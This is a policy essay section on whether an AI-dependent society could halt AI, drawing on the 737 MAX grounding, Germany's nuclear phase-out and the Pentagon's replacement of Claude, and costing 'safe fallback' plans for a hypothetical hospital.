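The FAA was much slower to ground the 737 MAX. A crash in Indonesia killed 189 people in October 2018. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed two days later.

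This is good evidence that regulators wait too long, but weaker evidence that dependence makes them wait. US airlines had only about 70 of the jets, and the FAA had already told pilots how to handle the fault, which probably made waiting seem safe. The comparison with AI also fails because the airlines could fly other aircraft, whereas customers would have no alternative if a flaw affected language models in general.

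Both of these stops followed a disaster, as did Germany's. Barnett and colleagues think governments may similarly need an AI emergency before they are worried enough to consider a halt.

Germany's nuclear phase-out is the best evidence that fear of blame can lead a government to shut down a technology its society depends on. In 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of the country's reactors, which produced more than a fifth of its electricity. Days after the Fukushima disaster began in March 2011, it took the oldest reactors offline, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. Many voters disliked nuclear power, so politicians risked more by keeping the reactors than by closing them. Stephen Jarvis and other economists later estimated that the closures did more harm than good, mostly because power companies burned more coal and the pollution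 killed people.

Germany's nuclear phase-out was popular, but it still ran late because the government kept the last three reactors running until April 2023 to get through a gas shortage. The comparison with AI fails because electricity from coal works just as well as electricity from uranium, so most Germans wouldn't have noticed which reactors were off, but anyone who uses a chatbot would notice losing it.

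The Chinese case disrupted users the least. In June 2025, companies including Tencent and Moonshot disabled photo recognition in their chatbots during the national university entrance exams, to keep the roughly 13 million candidates from photographing questions and getting answers. A company that left the feature on risked being blamed for a cheating scandal. Users lost one feature for a few hours, far less than a shutdown would take away. But the case suggests that people will tolerate a stop more easily if it is predictable and they know when it will end.

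### The Pentagon's attempt to drop Claude

The Pentagon is the only institution that has tried to remove a language model from work on which lives depended. Anthropic announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude became the first model on the military's classified networks. The two sides fell out because Anthropic wouldn't let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In early March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using the company's products after a six-month phase-out.

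The military had come to depend on Claude in about eight months. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that, before the ban, one official conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran.

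Many staff didn't want to switch from Claude. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes people who delayed because they were still using Claude to automate tasks, and a federal agency that planned to go slowly, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. Others obeyed and went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting and intelligence software, had to rebuild parts of it. The head of one contractor said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

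The switch seems to have gone faster than that. On 10 September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Later that month, a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

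Michael was defending his own department's decision, and no outside check of the 90% figure has been found. Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in late October, in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement. But two of the reports they link to about the military's difficulties date from March, so Michael's account is probably a better guide to the situation in September.

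The case is evidence against the strongest version of the dependence argument, because determined leaders forced through a change during a war even though many of their staff thought the replacements were worse. But they only replaced one company's AI with another's. If the order had covered every language model, far more of the military's staff would have had to go back to Excel. The dispute was also about contract terms, so it doesn't show whether officials would stop a useful system on uncertain evidence that it was dangerous.

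Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. Toh and Mullins think the more basic problem is that the military mostly rents its AI. Palantir, for example, owns Maven even though taxpayers funded its development. They want the government to rebuild its own expertise, especially in managing the data that models use. That would cost more at first, but would make it easier for the military to change suppliers or do without one.

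### Safe fallback in one hospital

The main reply to the dependence argument is that societies can prepare in advance to make stopping AI less disruptive. Under a proposal called safe fallback, regulators would require AI companies and essential services to prepare a weaker but more trustworthy replacement for each important use of AI, and to practise switching to it. Hospitals keep backup generators for a similar reason, but a generator produces the same electricity as the grid, and it is less obvious what should replace an AI model.

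A hypothetical hospital has 3,000 staff, 1,000 of whom use a hosted model to summarise records, translate for patients and draft notes. It also has separate software that flags clots on brain scans. The hospital would first work out how long it could manage without AI for each task. It might have minutes for a stroke scan, an hour for a translation and several days for notes. It would then put a specialist on call to read the scans, arrange telephone interpreters and let doctors type their own notes.

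If the developer discovered a dangerous fault in the hosted model, it would alert the hospital and send the hospital's requests to an older model. The developer and the hospital would already have adapted the hospital's instructions to the older model and tested them. Staff would check the older model's answers more carefully than usual, and the hospital would require a person's approval for every action it took. The hospital would return to the newer model once the developer had fixed the fault and tested the repair.

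Without the same connections to other software, the older model will be much less useful than its test scores suggest. One US official told Vincent that work that takes 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official said this was because the government's AI platform couldn't run agents or work inside an email inbox.

The cost can be modest. The figures below are illustrative.

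| Preparation | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Drills | 1,000 users work without AI for one day and lose 5.5% of their time, at $60 an hour | $26,000 |
| Standby model | A server at the hospital and part of an engineer's time | $150,000 |
| Stroke specialist | One on call every night, at $1,500 a night | $550,000 |
| Total | | About $730,000 |

If the hospital spends $300 million a year on staff, this adds about 0.25%. Drills cost the least because people keep working during them, but more slowly. If every American workplace spent one day a year without AI, the cost would be about $1.4 billion, or less than 0.01% of annual pay.

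A developer that withdraws its newest model can run an older standby model on the same chips. But if a company that handles 40% of a country's AI requests shuts down, its rivals would have to handle two-thirds more requests than usual to replace it, and they are unlikely to have that much spare capacity.

Older models would not help if the government gave in to strikers and ordered every language model off. The hospital would have to rely immediately on its specialists, interpreters and keyboards. A country that expected to need a general shutdown would therefore have to spend more on people and simple software, while one worried about a single faulty model could rely mainly on the previous version.

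A government can also limit the disruption by stopping something less essential. Barnett suggests restricting the training of more powerful models while people keep using existing ones. Investors who had paid for new data centres would still object, but no hospital would lose a tool it already had. A dependent society could therefore accept a freeze on development more easily than any of the strikers' other possible demands.

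### How fallbacks fail

A fallback that works when it is installed may not work five years later. Specialists retire, software changes, and managers cut drills to save money because nobody has ever needed them. An older model kept as a fallback also falls further behind newer ones. If the last version people fully trusted is several generations old, returning to it may feel almost as bad as having no AI.

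Reliable AI makes this dependence worse because people get less practice working without it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run. In the model, a society that delegated its work to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. The paper recommends "fire drills" to maintain people's skills.

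That last prediction is hard to believe, because people can train as doctors from scratch in about a decade if someone is left to teach them. The researchers say the evidence supports the model's rates of skill loss but not its tipping points. Their case for drills doesn't depend on the tipping points, though the Polish colonoscopy study suggests drills alone may not be enough.

A fallback can also share the faults of the system it replaces. An older model from the same developer may have been trained on much of the same data and be vulnerable to the same jailbreak. Sienicki and Sienicki warn more generally that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure or institutions. For instance, a hospital's main and backup models might run in the same data centre or need the same login service.

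Suppose the hospital's main system and its fallback each fail on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, the hospital loses both on one day in 10,000. If half of the main system's failures also take out the fallback, it loses both on one day in 200, which is 50 times as often. A second supplier or a paper form would reduce that risk more than a third model from the same company.

Switching suppliers carries its own risk because each model makes different kinds of mistakes, and people learn from experience which answers to check. In Scientific American, a researcher who studies overreliance on machines worries that Pentagon staff will keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement makes different ones. Drills should use the actual fallback model, so that staff see its mistakes before they have to rely on it.

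Newman would avoid much of the problem by keeping advanced AI out of critical systems and by not letting too much of the economy depend on one design. This would be the most reliable protection, because those critical systems would not need a fallback for AI. But a hospital that refused AI stroke software would probably delay treatment for some patients every year to prepare for a shutdown that might never happen. For uses like that, it is probably better to install the software and keep a specialist on call as a fallback.

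A month-long user strike would also serve as a very large drill. In the running example, 33 of every 49 chatbot users would have worked without AI for a month, so a shutdown ordered at the end of the strike would mainly cost the other 16. By the earlier method, the added cost of a further month would fall from $29.5 billion to about $9.6 billion, and the probability of a $1 trillion disaster needed to justify a shutdown would fall from 3% to about 1%. The real fall would probably be smaller, because the people who find AI easiest to give up are the most likely to strike. Hospitals and banks would also get much less practice than their customers, because their own AI would keep running during a user strike.
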